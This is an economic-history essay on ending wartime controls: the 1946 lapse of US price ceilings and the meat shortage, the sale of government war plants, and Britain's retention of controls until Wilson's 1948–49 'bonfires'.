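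Raising the ceiling does little to change this. At $22, he hopes for an extra $8 and still gains by waiting if he thinks the chance of decontrol is better than one in eight. Setting a firm date for decontrol gives him even more reason to wait, because he becomes nearly certain of the higher price as the date approaches. A memorandum in the papers of Marriner Eccles, the Federal Reserve's chairman, raised this objection to rigid rules on the timing of decontrol (FRASER holds the text).

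If many sellers do the same, shops run short and voters become angry, which makes politicians more likely to end the ceilings. The clothing maker sees this and has even more reason to wait, without needing to conspire with anyone.

Truman gave much the same account in a broadcast on the night of the veto (Truman Library, 1946). He said nobody wants to sell goods this week if he can get a better price next week, and claimed this had been happening for about a month with cattle, hogs and clothing. His veto message also described an effect on production that the suit example leaves out. A manufacturer who expects higher prices delays his own deliveries and tries to stock up on materials, while his suppliers delay theirs for the same reason. Factories can then run out of parts even though the parts exist.

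When ceilings lapsed in July, the incentive reversed. Ranchers had good reason to sell at once, because prices were high and ceilings might return in August. Trucks full of animals queued for four miles at Omaha, and drivers hosed down the stock to keep it alive in the heat, according to Time's *Leveling Off?*.

The price office's expiry date let Congress supervise it and change its terms, but it also gave sellers who could store goods a reason to hold them back until they knew whether controls would continue. This was a disadvantage of controlling an emergency agency through a sunset clause. Early renewal would have reduced the problem in 1946, but only by postponing it to 1947.

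### The meat shortage

Meat was plentiful in July and August but became very scarce once the ceilings returned. Truman insisted that price control was not to blame. At a press conference on 26 September, he said that over the summer ranchers had rushed to slaughter thin cattle they would normally have fattened and sold in the autumn, and that a drought in the Southwest had made things worse (transcript, American Presidency Project). He said lifting the ceilings again would hurt the supply later.

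His party was less patient. John McCormack, the House majority leader, wanted to suspend meat ceilings for 60 days, which would have lasted past the election on 5 November. About 40,000 packinghouse workers were idle in Chicago. Party leaders asked Hannegan to take up the meat shortage with the Decontrol Board, which was supposed to be free of politics. Time called the request shameless.

In an interview for BackStory's *Where's the Beef?*, the historian Meg Jacobs describes the meat shortage as a strike by the industry. She says that slaughtering fell 80 percent from a year earlier. Businesses ran newspaper advertisements telling readers who wanted roast beef to support abolishing the price office. Jacobs also found a housewife's letter to Truman that read, in full, "How about some meat?"

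The industry certainly campaigned against the ceilings, but the shortage could have happened without the degree of coordination that "strike" suggests. Truman described empty packing plants and millions of cattle still on ranches and in feedlots, so ranchers and feeders probably held back more animals than the packers did. Some had an ordinary reason to wait, because steers gain weight as they are kept. The corn crop was a record, and the USDA's *Livestock and Wool Situation* (1946) reported that prices for the better grades of steer had risen sharply that summer while those for poorer grades had barely moved. A farmer with cheap corn would have wanted to fatten his cattle even if he expected the ceilings to last.

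On 14 October Truman gave in. In a broadcast that the Truman Library (1946) reproduces, he still blamed Congress and the summer slaughter, but he now also said that sellers were gambling on the end of price control. He listed the alternatives he had rejected:

- A temporary suspension of the ceilings would bring a glut and then another shortage.
- A higher ceiling would fail because ranchers would still hold out for decontrol.
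- Seizing the packing plants would be useless without animals to put through them.
- Seizing the cattle was impracticable because they were spread across the whole country.
- Other countries had little meat to spare, and their people needed it more.

The government lifted the ceilings on livestock and meat the next day. In Washington, pork chops went from 43 cents a pound to a dollar and hamburger from 30 cents to 55, according to The Charlotte News.

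Truman considered using a wartime power to seize cattle from farms but decided against it. The price office still had its statute and thousands of staff, but it could not make anyone bring cattle to market.

### The election and the end of general price control

The Republicans won control of Congress on 5 November for the first time in 16 years. Rude (2016), in *The 'Beefsteak Election'*, attributes the result mostly to meat, though she also mentions Truman's conflicts with unions and growing fear of communism. Jacobs also calls meat a central issue. The election came three weeks after decontrol, so voters could have been angry about the earlier shortage, the new prices or both.

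Four days later Truman ended all wage controls and all price ceilings except those on sugar, rice and rents. The price administrator had advised him that the remaining ceilings would do more harm than good once so many other prices were free. For example, if builders' hardware had a ceiling and garden tools did not, steel would go into garden tools. In his statement (Truman Library, 1946), Truman also said that ending controls one at a time had led sellers to hold back more goods, because those whose prices were still controlled hoped "their turn will come next". He thought some were holding back goods to force him to end the controls.

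The election probably affected when price control ended more than whether it ended. *Decontrol in U.S.A* (1946), an editorial in the New Zealand newspaper *The Press*, traced the decline of price control to the rush to end rationing in 1945 and argued that the vote could have hastened the end only a little. Truman had already ordered faster decontrol on 14 October, and the July law would have closed the agency in June 1947 whoever won.

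### Would renewal have prevented the inflation?

The case for renewing price control starts with the record of the Office of Price Administration. Consumer prices rose only 4.1 percent in the 34 months to March 1946, according to the agency's *Eighteenth Quarterly Report for the Period Ended June 30, 1946* (1946). They rose 2.4 percent in the next three months, as the campaign against controls peaked and the agency approved many increases. Civilian production and peacetime profits both reached record levels, so it is hard to argue that the ceilings were holding back industry in general. If supply was catching up quickly, another year of firm ceilings might have brought the country through the worst of the shortage.

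Opponents replied that the ceilings had hidden the inflation. Henry Hazlitt, an economic journalist, argued in 1946 that price control had caused the meat shortage. In *Meat and the Speed of Decontrol*, he pointed out that prices soared after decontrol but started to fall within days. The price office itself had estimated in 1944 that up to 17 percent of the meat trade was on the black market (National Park Service, 2023). The president of the Omaha stockyards claimed in July 1946 that 80 percent of consumers were already paying more than the ceiling for meat. He had an interest in saying so, but the black market was clearly large.

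Official prices overstate the jump after decontrol because they leave out black-market sales. Suppose that before October one pound of pork chops in six sold illegally at 80 cents and the rest sold at the ceiling of 43 cents. The average price was then about 49 cents. A rise to a dollar would be an increase of 133 percent over the ceiling price, but about 103 percent over the average price customers had been paying. The official price also meant little to shoppers who couldn't find any chops.

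The Bureau of Labor Statistics' consumer price index shows what happened over the following two years.

| Month | Consumer price index (1982–84 = 100) | Rise since June 1946 |
|---|---|---|
| June 1946 | 18.7 | – |
| July 1946 | 19.8 | 5.9% |
| October 1946 | 20.8 | 11.2% |
| December 1946 | 21.5 | 15.0% |
| June 1947 | 22.0 | 17.6% |
| December 1947 | 23.4 | 25.1% |
| August 1948 | 24.5 | 31.0% |
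| December 1948 | 24.1 | 28.9% |

About half the price rise to the August 1948 peak came in the six months after the law first lapsed. That fits both views, since ending effective control and releasing hidden inflation would each produce a jump. Supporters of renewal have more difficulty explaining why prices rose another 11 percent between June 1947 and August 1948, after the date by which Truman had agreed to end nearly all the ceilings. Demand was evidently still strong, so a year's renewal would probably have delayed much of the inflation without preventing it.

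But delay could still have helped. Prices might have risen less in 1947 if workers had not lost buying power in 1946 and then sought higher wages to make up for it. Families on fixed incomes would also have had more time before their food bills rose. The hidden-inflation argument is strongest for meat, which had a large black market, and weaker for rents, because tenants whose landlords obeyed the ceiling did pay less.

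Jacobs puts more weight on who gained from the controls. She says that Americans ate more meat per person during the war than before it, and that the poorest gained most. *Pocketbook Politics* places the price office in a much longer struggle by shoppers for affordable goods, which small businesses resisted because they feared that low prices and high wages would bankrupt them. This helps explain why the agency had more popular support than the War Production Board. But that support was fragile, since shoppers who valued cheap meat had little reason to defend a price ceiling when butchers had no meat to sell.

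### Rent, sugar and rice

Truman kept rent control because tenants could not go without housing as they could go without expensive meat. Landlords also could not easily keep buildings off the rental market until the law changed, although they could leave flats empty or try to sell them. Sugar was still scarce worldwide, and the government continued to ration it and fix its price.

The price office became part of the Office of Temporary Controls in December 1946 and officially ended on 31 May 1947. Much of its staff moved to other agencies. The Housing Expediter received 6,360 employees along with rent control, and the Department of Agriculture received 2,685 along with sugar controls. These transfers totaled over 9,000 people, compared with a staff of 12,680 at the end of March. Only 619 remained at the end of May to wind up the office.

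Congress had meanwhile extended sugar rationing and price control over sugar and rice to 31 October 1947. Truman thought that was too early to end the controls, but supplies improved faster than he had expected. The Secretary of Agriculture ended household sugar rationing on 11 June 1947 but kept it for industrial users.

Rent control lasted much longer. When the Housing Expediter took over its administration in May 1947, rent control covered 620 areas containing 86.5 percent of the nonfarm rental homes in the continental United States. The price office had ended rent control in several areas that spring, mainly because it had run short of money to administer it. Congress then passed a separate rent control law, the Housing and Rent Act of 1947, and renewed it into the 1950s.

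## Selling the government's war plants, 1944 to 1955

Price controls could simply expire, but a government steel works would still need an owner. According to *Postlude to War*, the government built about $16 billion of new facilities during the war, and private companies ran many of them. Steinmeyer (1969), in *Disposition of Surplus War Property*, cites a cautious estimate that the surplus plants would add a quarter to the country's prewar productive capacity. Whoever acquired them would gain considerable economic power, as would anyone who received an AGI project's computers and models.

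In 1940 large manufacturers were unwilling to build munitions plants with their own money. They had lived with idle capacity for ten years and remembered how abruptly the government had cancelled contracts after the First World War. A tax concession on new plant was little use to a company that doubted it would make a profit. The government then offered to repay building costs in sixty instalments, but a company had to borrow the money first, and its bank would count the loan against its ordinary credit.

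The Reconstruction Finance Corporation got round this in August 1940 by creating the Defense Plant Corporation, which paid for plants itself and leased them to companies for the length of the emergency. The companies risked no capital, and their war contracts covered the rent. Many leases also gave the company an option to buy the plant after the war.

An option lets its holder buy on agreed terms but doesn't require it. Suppose a lease lets a company buy a $10 million plant for $6 million when the war ends. If the plant is worth $8 million by then, the company buys it and gains $2 million. If it is worth only $3 million, the company can ignore the option and bid $3 million like anyone else. The government bears the loss if the plant's value falls below the option price, and the company keeps any value above that price.

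The wartime operator had other advantages. Its staff knew the machinery, and sometimes its own buildings stood on the same site. At Chester, Pennsylvania, the government had put a $21.1 million shipyard on a company's land. The government still had the yard in 1949 because the company would neither sell the land nor offer a decent price for the yard.

### The Surplus Property Act

Will Clayton, who ran the first surplus office, wanted the president to appoint a single administrator with the Senate's consent. He wanted Congress to leave that administrator largely free to sell the surplus property. Many senators wanted to use the property to shape the postwar economy. Senator Edwin Johnson proposed keeping durable goods off the market for five years, and Representative Jerry Voorhis proposed that the government lease its plants and never sell them. Congress rejected both ideas. Members of the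 two houses then spent three weeks merging their bills, and the House's chief negotiator said he was tired of the subject and wanted to get rid of it.

The law Congress passed listed 20 objectives (U.S. Congress, 1944). They included selling promptly, preventing speculation, avoiding market disruption, encouraging full employment, discouraging monopoly, strengthening small business, supporting family farms and helping veterans set up on their own. The last was to get fair value for the government, "except as otherwise provided".

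Federal agencies had first claim on any surplus, followed by states and local governments. The Smaller War Plants Corporation, a government body that helped small manufacturers, could buy property with the same priority as a federal agency and resell it to those manufacturers. Veterans were to have "suitable preferences", but the act did not specify exactly where they ranked.

Large plants had extra rules. If a plant had cost $5 million or more and belonged to a listed class, such as steel, aluminium or synthetic rubber, officials had to send Congress a plan and wait 30 days before selling it, though they could lease it sooner for up to five years. Before selling a private buyer anything that had cost $1 million or more, they had to ask the Attorney General whether the sale would break antitrust law. He had up to 90 days to answer.

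Suppose an official has to sell a factory that cost $8 million. Its wartime operator, already the largest company in its industry, offers $4 million in cash and can reopen it next month. Three small companies offer $2.5 million over ten years, but they need time to divide the building and find loans. The operator's offer is better for speed, revenue and immediate employment, but worse for competition. If a group of veterans also wants the machine tools, selling those separately may leave the factory unusable. The act did not rank its 20 objectives, so officials had to decide for themselves how much revenue to give up for a new competitor.

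Disposal officials often blamed the act for their slow progress. The Senate Committee on Expenditures in the Executive Departments' *Investigation of Surplus Property and Its Disposal* (1948) rejected this excuse and blamed poor business methods. Steinmeyer thinks the preferences did slow sales but finds that no administrator tried to achieve the act's social aims. Both judgments are plausible, since the conflicts were real and officials usually settled them in favour of the easiest sale.

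### A succession of disposal agencies

Five bodies took charge of surplus property in just over two years, before a permanent agency inherited what was left.

| Body | Began work | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Surplus War Property Administration | February 1944 | Set policy under an executive order |
| Surplus Property Board | January 1945 | Three members set policy under the act |
| Surplus Property Administration | October 1945 | A single administrator set policy |
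| War Assets Corporation | January 1946 | Sold property, and soon set policy too |
| War Assets Administration | March 1946 | Set policy and sold most domestic surplus |
| General Services Administration | July 1949 | Took over the remainder and managed government property in general |

Until 1946 one group of officials wrote the rules and other agencies did the selling, with the Reconstruction Finance Corporation handling the plants. Stuart Symington, the sole administrator in 1945, complained that the corporation's staff made deals easily with big companies and haggled with small ones. The Senate committee thought each reorganization had caused delay, because staff had to learn new procedures while the surplus piled up.

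The War Assets Administration employed more than 58,000 people in the autumn of 1946, well over twice as many as the War Production Board had once employed. It grew while most other war agencies were shrinking or closing, because it had to find, count, guard and sell the property they had left behind.

At the end of October 1945 the government held nearly $7 billion of unsold surplus, and sales that month equalled only 1.5 percent of the total. It had listed more than 100 aircraft plants and sold six small ones. In the last quarter of the year another $1.7 billion of industrial property was added to the surplus.

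When the War Assets Administration closed on 30 June 1949, it and its predecessors had received property that had originally cost $27.2 billion. They had sold $15.1 billion of it for $4.1 billion and given away, scrapped or otherwise disposed of another $10.3 billion. Running the programme cost $1.1 billion. The remaining property, which had originally cost $1.8 billion, went to the General Services Administration. About three-quarters of it was land and buildings, including many plants.

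These figures make the sales look worse than they were. The agency listed everything at its original cost, so a worn-out truck worth $200 might be listed at $3,000. Plants recovered more of their original cost than most other surplus did. By March 1948 officials had disposed of 770 of the 1,257 surplus war plants, for 39 percent of what they had cost.

### Aluminium, steel and two pipelines

Before the war the Aluminum Company of America (Alcoa) made all the country's new aluminium. During the war it also ran government plants. In March 1945 Judge Learned Hand found that Alcoa had an illegal monopoly but put off deciding whether to break it up until it was clear who would get those plants. The Attorney General, Francis Biddle, concluded that none of them could go to Alcoa.

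Symington cancelled Alcoa's leases on seven plants. He hoped the company would keep them running until he found other operators, but it refused, so he needed a replacement quickly. Reynolds Metals was the obvious candidate. However, it needed Alcoa's patents to run the Hurricane Creek works in Arkansas at a profit, and Congress disliked the idea of a subsidy. In January 1946 Alcoa agreed to let Reynolds use the patents.

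Reynolds and companies run by the industrialist Henry Kaiser then leased most of the government's aluminium plants. The largest lease in early 1946, for a plant that had cost $47.6 million, went to Kaiser-Frazer. Because these deals began as leases, the plants initially had no sale price to compare with their cost. Reynolds later bought the Hurricane Creek plant.

By the Korean War, Alcoa had about 50 percent of aluminium production, Reynolds 30 percent and Kaiser 20 percent. This was the programme's clearest success against monopoly, though it replaced one large producer with only three. Alcoa still grew between 1945 and 1950, and officials eventually let it buy the government plant at Massena, New York, in return for closing an old one nearby.

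The steel works at Geneva, Utah, by contrast, went to its wartime operator, United States Steel, which had designed, built and run it for the government at a cost of about $200 million. In May 1946 the company offered $40 million for the plant and $7.5 million for its stocks of materials, and promised to spend another $18.6 million on the plant. Two rival bidders offered more than $130 million each, but one wanted to pay over many years and the other would have had to sell shares to raise the money. Colorado Fuel and Iron did have serious backing, but it proposed a lease under which the government would first spend $47.9 million on improvements.

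United States Steel paid only 20 percent of what the plant had cost to build, but wartime construction was expensive. Officials estimated that the plant was worth $103 million after allowing for peacetime building costs and wear. The company paid 39 percent of that estimate, which is still low.

Biddle had ruled in 1945 that United States Steel could not buy Geneva. His successor, Tom Clark, approved the sale because he did not think it would violate the antitrust laws. In April 1946 his Antitrust Division had advised him that the purchase was inconsistent with the Surplus Property Act's objectives, but the public did not learn of this for almost a year. Clark and his staff could both have been right, because a large company can become more dominant without breaking the law. The act directed officials to discourage monopoly, but it required the Attorney General to consider only whether a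 sale would be illegal.

In June Colorado Fuel and Iron offered to match its rival's terms, except that it would pay $38 million through a 30-year mortgage. Steinmeyer found no reply in the agency's files. Officials evidently valued cash and a quick handover more than a new competitor in the West.

The third sale shows how much the conditions attached to a plant could affect its price. The Big Inch pipeline carried crude oil 1,254 miles from Texas to the Philadelphia area, and the Little Big Inch carried refined products 1,475 miles to the New York area. The government had built them for more than $143 million because German submarines were sinking tankers. In 1946 officials offered to sell them on condition that the buyer use them only for petroleum. The best bid with adequate financing was $66 million for the pair.

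The agency's new head, Robert Littlejohn, rejected all 16 bids and dropped the condition. Coal companies had objected to using the lines for natural gas, and some tanker owners had objected to using them for oil. In February 1947 the Texas Eastern Transmission Corporation won the lines with a bid of $143.1 million, close to their full cost. The government kept the right to take the lines back in an emergency and have them carrying petroleum again within 90 days.

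### Plants the government kept or could reclaim

Congress treated synthetic rubber differently because no wartime material had been more critical. In March 1947 it halted the sale of the rubber plants. It found the industry's plan for private ownership unsuitable, and in April 1948 title to the plants returned to the Reconstruction Finance Corporation. Private companies kept operating them under government contracts. Congress authorized their sale in 1953, and most passed to private owners in 1955.

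The armed services also wanted to keep some control over property they had declared surplus. The Senate Committee on Expenditures in the Executive Departments reported that before November 1946 they had been tagging the best surplus machine tools for a military reserve, apparently without formal authority. Their joint Munitions Board was also telling the War Assets Administration to add a "national security clause" when it sold certain plants. A buyer who accepted the clause could not substantially alter the plant, and the government could take it back in another emergency.

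The War Assets Administration objected that the clause lowered prices and put off buyers. Congress sided with the services in August 1947 and gave the clause a legal basis, initially for 178 plants. Representative Lyndon Johnson pressed Truman to hold back plants for defence, and in April 1948 Truman froze most of the remaining sales for 30 days. The Munitions Board then put another 114 plants under the clause.

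The National Industrial Reserve Act of 1948 made these arrangements longer-term. An owner had to be able to return the plant to war production within 30 days. If nobody would buy a plant on those terms, the War Assets Administration could transfer it to the Federal Works Agency, a peacetime body, to hold in reserve. By the end of March 1949, officials had sold 100 restricted plants, leased 38, and still held 41.

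The clause resembled a residual power, except that it applied to particular factories. The government could sell a plant, close the agency that had sold it and still have a claim on the building. Congress had passed the 1944 act to return property to civilian use, but the clause came into force as relations with the Soviet Union worsened. By then the government had already sold many of the best plants without it.

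### Who gained control

The five largest plant sales in the last quarter of 1946 all went to the company that had run the plant during the war.

| Plant | Cost ($ million) | Price ($ million) | Price as share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republic Steel, Chicago | 91.1 | 35.0 | 38% |
| Inland Steel, Chicago | 34.3 | 13.3 | 39% |
| Dow Magnesium, Velasco, Texas | 30.4 | 20.1 | 66% |
| Dow Chemical, Velasco, Texas | 17.0 | 14.5 | 85% |
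| Douglas Aircraft, Long Beach | 11.6 | 3.7 | 32% |

Some property went to public institutions. Iowa State's agricultural college received a $31 million shell-loading plant free, and the United Nations leased a former gyroscope factory at Lake Success, New York. But the 250 largest corporations, which had controlled about 65 percent of manufacturing capacity before the war, received 62 percent of the plants disposed of by June 1946, according to the War Assets Administration. Another count put their share at 70 percent. Steinmeyer concludes that the programme left industrial concentration roughly unchanged.

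He also suspects that the military officers who ran the War Assets Administration favoured companies that had worked well with the services, some of which had shared the army's interest in delaying civilian production in 1944. A simpler explanation, which fits most of the large sales, is that the wartime operator wanted the plant, knew how to run it and had the cash.

Officials also had reason to fear untested buyers. In July 1946 they let the Tucker Corporation, a new carmaker, move into the Dodge-Chrysler plant in Chicago, which had cost $120 million to $200 million, depending on the account. Ten months later the company had paid no rent, and one of the officials who had negotiated with it had gone to work for it at a substantial salary. By 1949 Tucker was bankrupt and the government was waiting for a court to return the plant.

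In *Planning for Peace*, Cain and Neumann (1981) also find no sign that the act reduced concentration, though they do not think war makes greater concentration inevitable. They argue that a government with such social aims should pursue them while mobilizing, even though this costs substantially more. By 1945 it was too late to decide how big a steel works should be or which company's engineers should learn to run it. Building several smaller works in 1942 would have given the government more possible buyers afterwards, but might have produced less steel for the money during the war.

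People who lived near the plants also gained. Garin and Rothbaum (2020), in *Was the Arsenal of Democracy an Engine of Mobility?*, compared counties that received a large government-financed plant for reasons specific to the war with counties that had looked similar in 1930. After the war, the plant counties had 30 percent higher manufacturing employment and 10 percent higher production wages, and both remained elevated until 2000. A later version, *The Long-Run Impacts of Public Industrial Investment on Local Development* (Garin and Rothbaum 2024), follows individuals. Men born in the plant counties before the war earned about $1,200 (2.5 percent) more a year as adults, in 2020 dollars, mainly because they had better-paid jobs nearby rather than because they grew up in a richer place.

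Planners put many of these plants outside the big cities for security, which makes the comparison more convincing than if they had chosen the places most likely to grow. But the comparison measures the effect of getting a plant, whoever owned it afterwards, so it can't show whether Utah would have done better if United States Steel had lost the bidding for Geneva.

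## Britain keeps its wartime controls, 1945 to 1959

Britain kept many wartime controls into the 1950s, and it controlled foreign exchange until 1979. In July 1946, when American price ceilings had lapsed, the British government began to ration bread, which it had never done during the war. But ministers had promised since 1944 not to keep restrictions for their own sake, and they dropped more than 200 regulations within five months of victory in Europe. Other controls stayed partly because Britain was much shorter of goods and dollars than the United States, and partly because the Labour government elected in July 1945 wanted to plan the economy in peacetime.

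### What became of the ministries

In November 1944 Clement Attlee, then deputy prime minister, told Parliament only that the future of the wartime departments was "under consideration" (Hansard, 1944). The Chancellor of the Exchequer, Sir John Anderson, gave a fuller answer in June 1945 (Hansard, 1945). Some of the ministries followed his plans fairly closely.

| Ministry | Plan in June 1945 | What happened |
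|---|---|---|
| Economic Warfare | Already closed | Closed in May 1945; the Foreign Office took over what was left |
| Production | None stated; shared a minister with the Board of Trade | Part of the Board of Trade by October 1945 |
| Information | Shrink until Japan's defeat, then leave publicity to each department | Closed in March 1946; replaced by the Central Office of Information |
| Aircraft Production | Undecided | Merged into the Ministry of Supply on 1 April 1946 |
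| War Transport | Keep | Became the Ministry of Transport in 1946 |
| Food | Keep while the government bought, priced and distributed food | Merged with the Ministry of Agriculture in 1955 |
| Supply | Undecided | Wound up in 1959 |

The Ministry of Economic Warfare had run the blockade of Germany, so it had little to do after victory. The government gave some of the Ministry of Information's duties to a new Central Office of Information, which produced publicity for all departments and lasted until 2012. Anderson had expected all the ministry's duties to return to separate departments.

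The Ministry of Production disappeared quickly, but somebody still had to divide scarce materials among departments. Attlee, now prime minister, explained in October 1945 that the Board of Trade could not do this fairly because it was "a large claimant for labour and materials". He moved the job to a joint arrangement between departments, supervised by ministers with no departmental interest in the result (Hansard, 1945).

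Besides equipping the army, the Ministry of Supply now took on aircraft production, the purchase of many ordinary government stores and the main responsibility for the engineering industry. It kept control over iron, steel and other metals, while the Board of Trade took over the remaining raw materials. According to The Aviation Historian, Attlee's government wanted a more coherent way of buying for the armed services and for similar civilian users, such as the nationalized airlines.

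Conservatives disliked this from the start. Hansard (1945) records one MP's complaint that the minister would become "a sort of Pooh-Bah", the character in *The Mikado* who holds nearly every office. The minister replied that government ordnance factories had spare capacity and could make badly needed housing fittings and medical supplies, though their main job was still to be ready for war.

In *Warfare State* (2005), the historian David Edgerton argues that Britain kept a large state apparatus for weapons research and production after 1945, with the Ministry of Supply at its centre, and that histories of the welfare state tend to overlook it. Attlee's statement supports him, since it lists equipment and research for the armed services as the ministry's primary duty. The date of the ministry's closure also supports him. The Conservatives returned to office in October 1951 and kept the ministry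 for another eight years, so Labour's belief in planning can't be the main reason it survived. The reference article *Minister of Supply* says that many Conservatives saw the ministry as a redundant middleman. Reginald Maudling, who had run it, agreed and refused to keep running it under Harold Macmillan, who eventually agreed to close it.

### Old regulations, new purposes

British ministers drew most of their economic powers from the Emergency Powers (Defence) Act, which Parliament passed in a single day in August 1939. The act let them make Defence Regulations, rules with the force of law, for purposes connected with the war. A second act in 1940 let them require people to place themselves and their property at the government's disposal. Parliament had to renew these powers every year.

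On 8 May 1945, VE Day, 687 of these regulations were in force. Herbert Morrison, the Home Secretary, withdrew 179 the next day. By 9 October 460 remained, according to figures his Labour successor, James Chuter Ede, gave Parliament (Hansard, 1945).

A court might have decided that ministers could not use the remaining wartime regulations for peacetime purposes, such as reserving timber for houses. In May 1945 the wartime coalition therefore published the Supplies and Services (Transitional Powers) Bill, which would have let the government apply existing regulations to peacetime needs for two years.

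The coalition broke up that month. Churchill's mainly Conservative caretaker government dropped the bill and extended the wartime acts by six months. In Hansard's *Emergency Powers (Defence) Bill*, the new Home Secretary, Sir Donald Somervell, said that such an important measure deserved proper debate and that the next Parliament should decide. Morrison, now in opposition, accused the government of surrendering to "vested interests". Somervell's reason was respectable, since an election was weeks away. The six-month extension also guaranteed that Parliament would have to look at the powers again.

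On 26 July Labour learned that it had won the election. The Cabinet Emergency Legislation Committee's *Supplies and Services (Transitional Powers) Bill* (1945) shows that within five days officials were considering whether to widen the bill to cover price control, foreign exchange and agreements between companies to limit competition. The main changes in the version that Ede brought to the Commons in October were that it gave ministers wider powers over prices and would last five years.

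The new law passed in December 1945. To use it, the government first made an Order in Council, a formal order in the king's name that needed no vote in Parliament. The order applied a wartime regulation to one or more of the law's new purposes, which included securing enough essential goods, sharing them fairly, resettling people leaving the forces and helping industry adjust to peace. Officials could then issue instructions and licences under the regulation much as before. Regulation 55, the broadest of the regulations, covered the production, movement, sale and use of "articles of any description".

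In 1944 an official might have refused a furniture maker timber because the army needed it. In 1946 the reason might have been that house builders needed it, but the furniture maker would fill in a similar form and an official could refuse him under the same regulation.

Parliament did get more control than it had during the war. Ministers could make new regulations under the act only on prices, and only until 24 February 1946. Either House could annul Orders in Council and, unlike in wartime, the more detailed orders that departments made under each regulation. But an order stood unless members voted it down, and Labour had nearly 400 of the 640 seats in the Commons. The procedure was therefore more useful for forcing a debate than for stopping the government.

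A companion measure kept other wartime rules in force until 31 December 1947. The minister who presented it said Parliament could then use the yearly bill for expiring laws to renew any rules it still needed (Hansard, *Emergency Laws (Transitional Provisions) Bill*). A confidential draft, the UK government's *Emergency Laws (Transitional Provisions)* (1945), also proposed making some Defence Regulations permanent.

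### Two years or five

The Conservatives accepted that the government needed most of these powers and did not vote against the bill in principle. In the debate of 15 October (Hansard, 1945), they disagreed with the government over how long it should keep the powers without asking Parliament again. Anthony Eden wanted two years, as in the coalition's draft. The coalition had expected the war against Japan to last perhaps another 18 months and had allowed six months after that. Eden thought two years was generous now that Japan was beaten, especially since Churchill's government had asked for its emergency powers every year while Britain was fighting for survival.

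Clement Davies, the Liberal leader, wanted the act to last one year instead of five. He pointed out that even the standing army needed Parliament's consent every year. Other critics noted that a five-year act would still be in force after the latest possible date for the next general election.

Ede replied that the Minister of Supply and his colleagues could not start long-term plans if they might lose their powers in two years. He also recalled that the government had removed controls within about two years of the First World War, and that a long depression had followed. In the United States, at least, decontrol was probably only a minor cause of the slump.

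Several members answered that Churchill had planned a long war with powers that had to be renewed every year. D. N. Pritt, a left-wing MP whom Labour had expelled, gave a more practical reason for a five-year term. He argued that a government that still had the country's support would get its renewal anyway, so asking for it would waste two or three days of debate and give the House of Lords a chance to start a constitutional crisis. The Commons voted 306 to 183 to keep the five-year term.

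Eden had the better argument about planning. But a long term for the controls had the advantage that British sellers had no early expiry date to wait for, unlike the Americans who held back goods in 1946.

### The extension of August 1947

By the summer of 1947 Britain was running out of dollars. It had borrowed $3.75 billion from the United States and promised in return to let foreigners exchange the pounds they earned for dollars. When these exchanges began in July, Britain lost dollars so quickly that the government suspended them five weeks later.

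During this crisis, on Friday 8 August, Morrison asked the Commons to widen the purposes of the 1945 act. Hansard's *Supplies And Services (Transitional Powers) Bill* (1947) records his reasons. The act did not mention the balance of trade. It referred to "maintaining" essential supplies, and a court might not agree that this covered, for example, directing materials to a factory making luxuries for export. The new bill added higher production and a better trade balance to the act's purposes. It gave no power to make new regulations and would expire with the act.

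Churchill thought the legal doubt was a pretext. If ministers only wanted to confirm their existing powers, he said, they could have brought in a short bill with little serious opposition. Instead they wanted to use the regulations to ensure that all the country's resources served "the interests of the community". He called this "a blank cheque for totalitarian government". The courts increasingly took a minister's word that an action was necessary, he argued, and Parliament was about to leave for the summer.

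"Totalitarian" was a wild exaggeration, since Parliament could still annul orders and voters could remove the government. But Churchill was right about the clause, because it is hard to think of an economic policy that a minister could not have defended as serving the interests of the community. The Commons at least dropped "Transitional" from the bill's title, which The Spectator's *At Westminster* (1947) said made the title much more accurate.

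Churchill also mentioned the power to direct people into jobs, which he said ministers had not dared to use in peacetime. The government revived this power in October 1947, and could do so within weeks of the August crisis because the wartime regulation was still in force. Under the Control of Engagement Order, most people looking for work had to go through a labour exchange, and officials could order them into essential jobs. Officials gave very few such orders, and the government ended the scheme in 1950.

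### How good were the reasons?

The shortage of dollars was the best reason for keeping some controls. The United States had stopped its wartime aid, known as Lend-Lease, in August 1945. Britain imported much of its food and raw materials and had to pay for them by exporting. If the government had let people buy whatever they could afford, they would have tried to buy more American wheat, tobacco and petrol than the country had dollars to pay for. Limiting imports and purchases of foreign currency dealt directly with this problem.

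Bread rationing, which lasted until July 1948, came partly from the same shortage and partly from poor harvests abroad. Britain also had to feed its occupation zone in Germany. Rationing bread in peacetime angered housewives and bakers, and a government that would face another election had little to gain from it, so it is hard to explain as an attempt to hold on to power.

Controls were a less reliable way to promote exports. Oliver Lyttelton, who had been Minister of Production, warned in October 1945 that officials would find it much harder to allocate materials in peacetime. The government had known how much steel its guns needed because it was buying them, but it could only guess how much cotton should go into dresses for foreign shops. Officials might also ask an exporter for proof of an order before giving him cotton, while his customer wanted to see the dress before ordering it. A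 factory that could sell nothing at home might also have to charge too much abroad, because a few export orders had to cover all its fixed costs.

Rationing to ensure fair shares had support in all parties. The coalition had promised in 1944 that while goods were unusually scarce, "the most urgent needs shall be met first". Ending rationing could fail if there was still a real shortage. Labour stopped rationing sweets in April 1949, but shops ran out and it had to ration them again in August.

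For clothes, by contrast, more than 70 percent of people in a government survey said by January 1949 that they were short of cash, not coupons, according to Irving (2014), in *The Birth of a Politician*. Coupons make shares more equal only if people could otherwise afford more than the ration.

The government also connected controls with full employment, but the coalition had doubted in its 1944 policy paper that mass unemployment would soon be the main problem. It expected too few workers to make all the goods people wanted. Unemployment stayed low in Britain, but it also stayed low in the United States after most controls had gone, so the British controls probably contributed little.

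Many in the Labour Party also wanted controls because they believed a government should plan production. The controls were poorly suited to this. Irving (2012), in *The Political Economy of State Controls*, finds that officials had designed almost all of them one at a time to meet a crisis and rarely thought of them as permanent. In 1947 a senior committee of civil servants found that nobody had up-to-date information on how departments were using them. That October the economist Alec Cairncross, then a civil servant, warned Harold Wilson, the new head of the Board of Trade, that none of the instruments worked properly.

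### Harold Wilson's bonfires

Wilson had spent part of the war allocating coal, so he knew the system well. He pressed for a review, and in February 1948 the Board of Trade gave the job to Lawrence Merriam, a wartime Plastics Controller. Merriam found that licensing vacuum flasks required 125,000 licences a year and 131 staff, cost more than £10,000 and achieved none of its aims.

On 4 November 1948, the day before Guy Fawkes Night, Wilson announced a "bonfire of controls". He lifted controls on more than 60 commodities and abolished the need for 200,000 licences. In March 1949 he ended clothes rationing and tore up his coupon book in front of the press. Later that month he announced a second bonfire, which covered another 25 materials and 900,000 licences.

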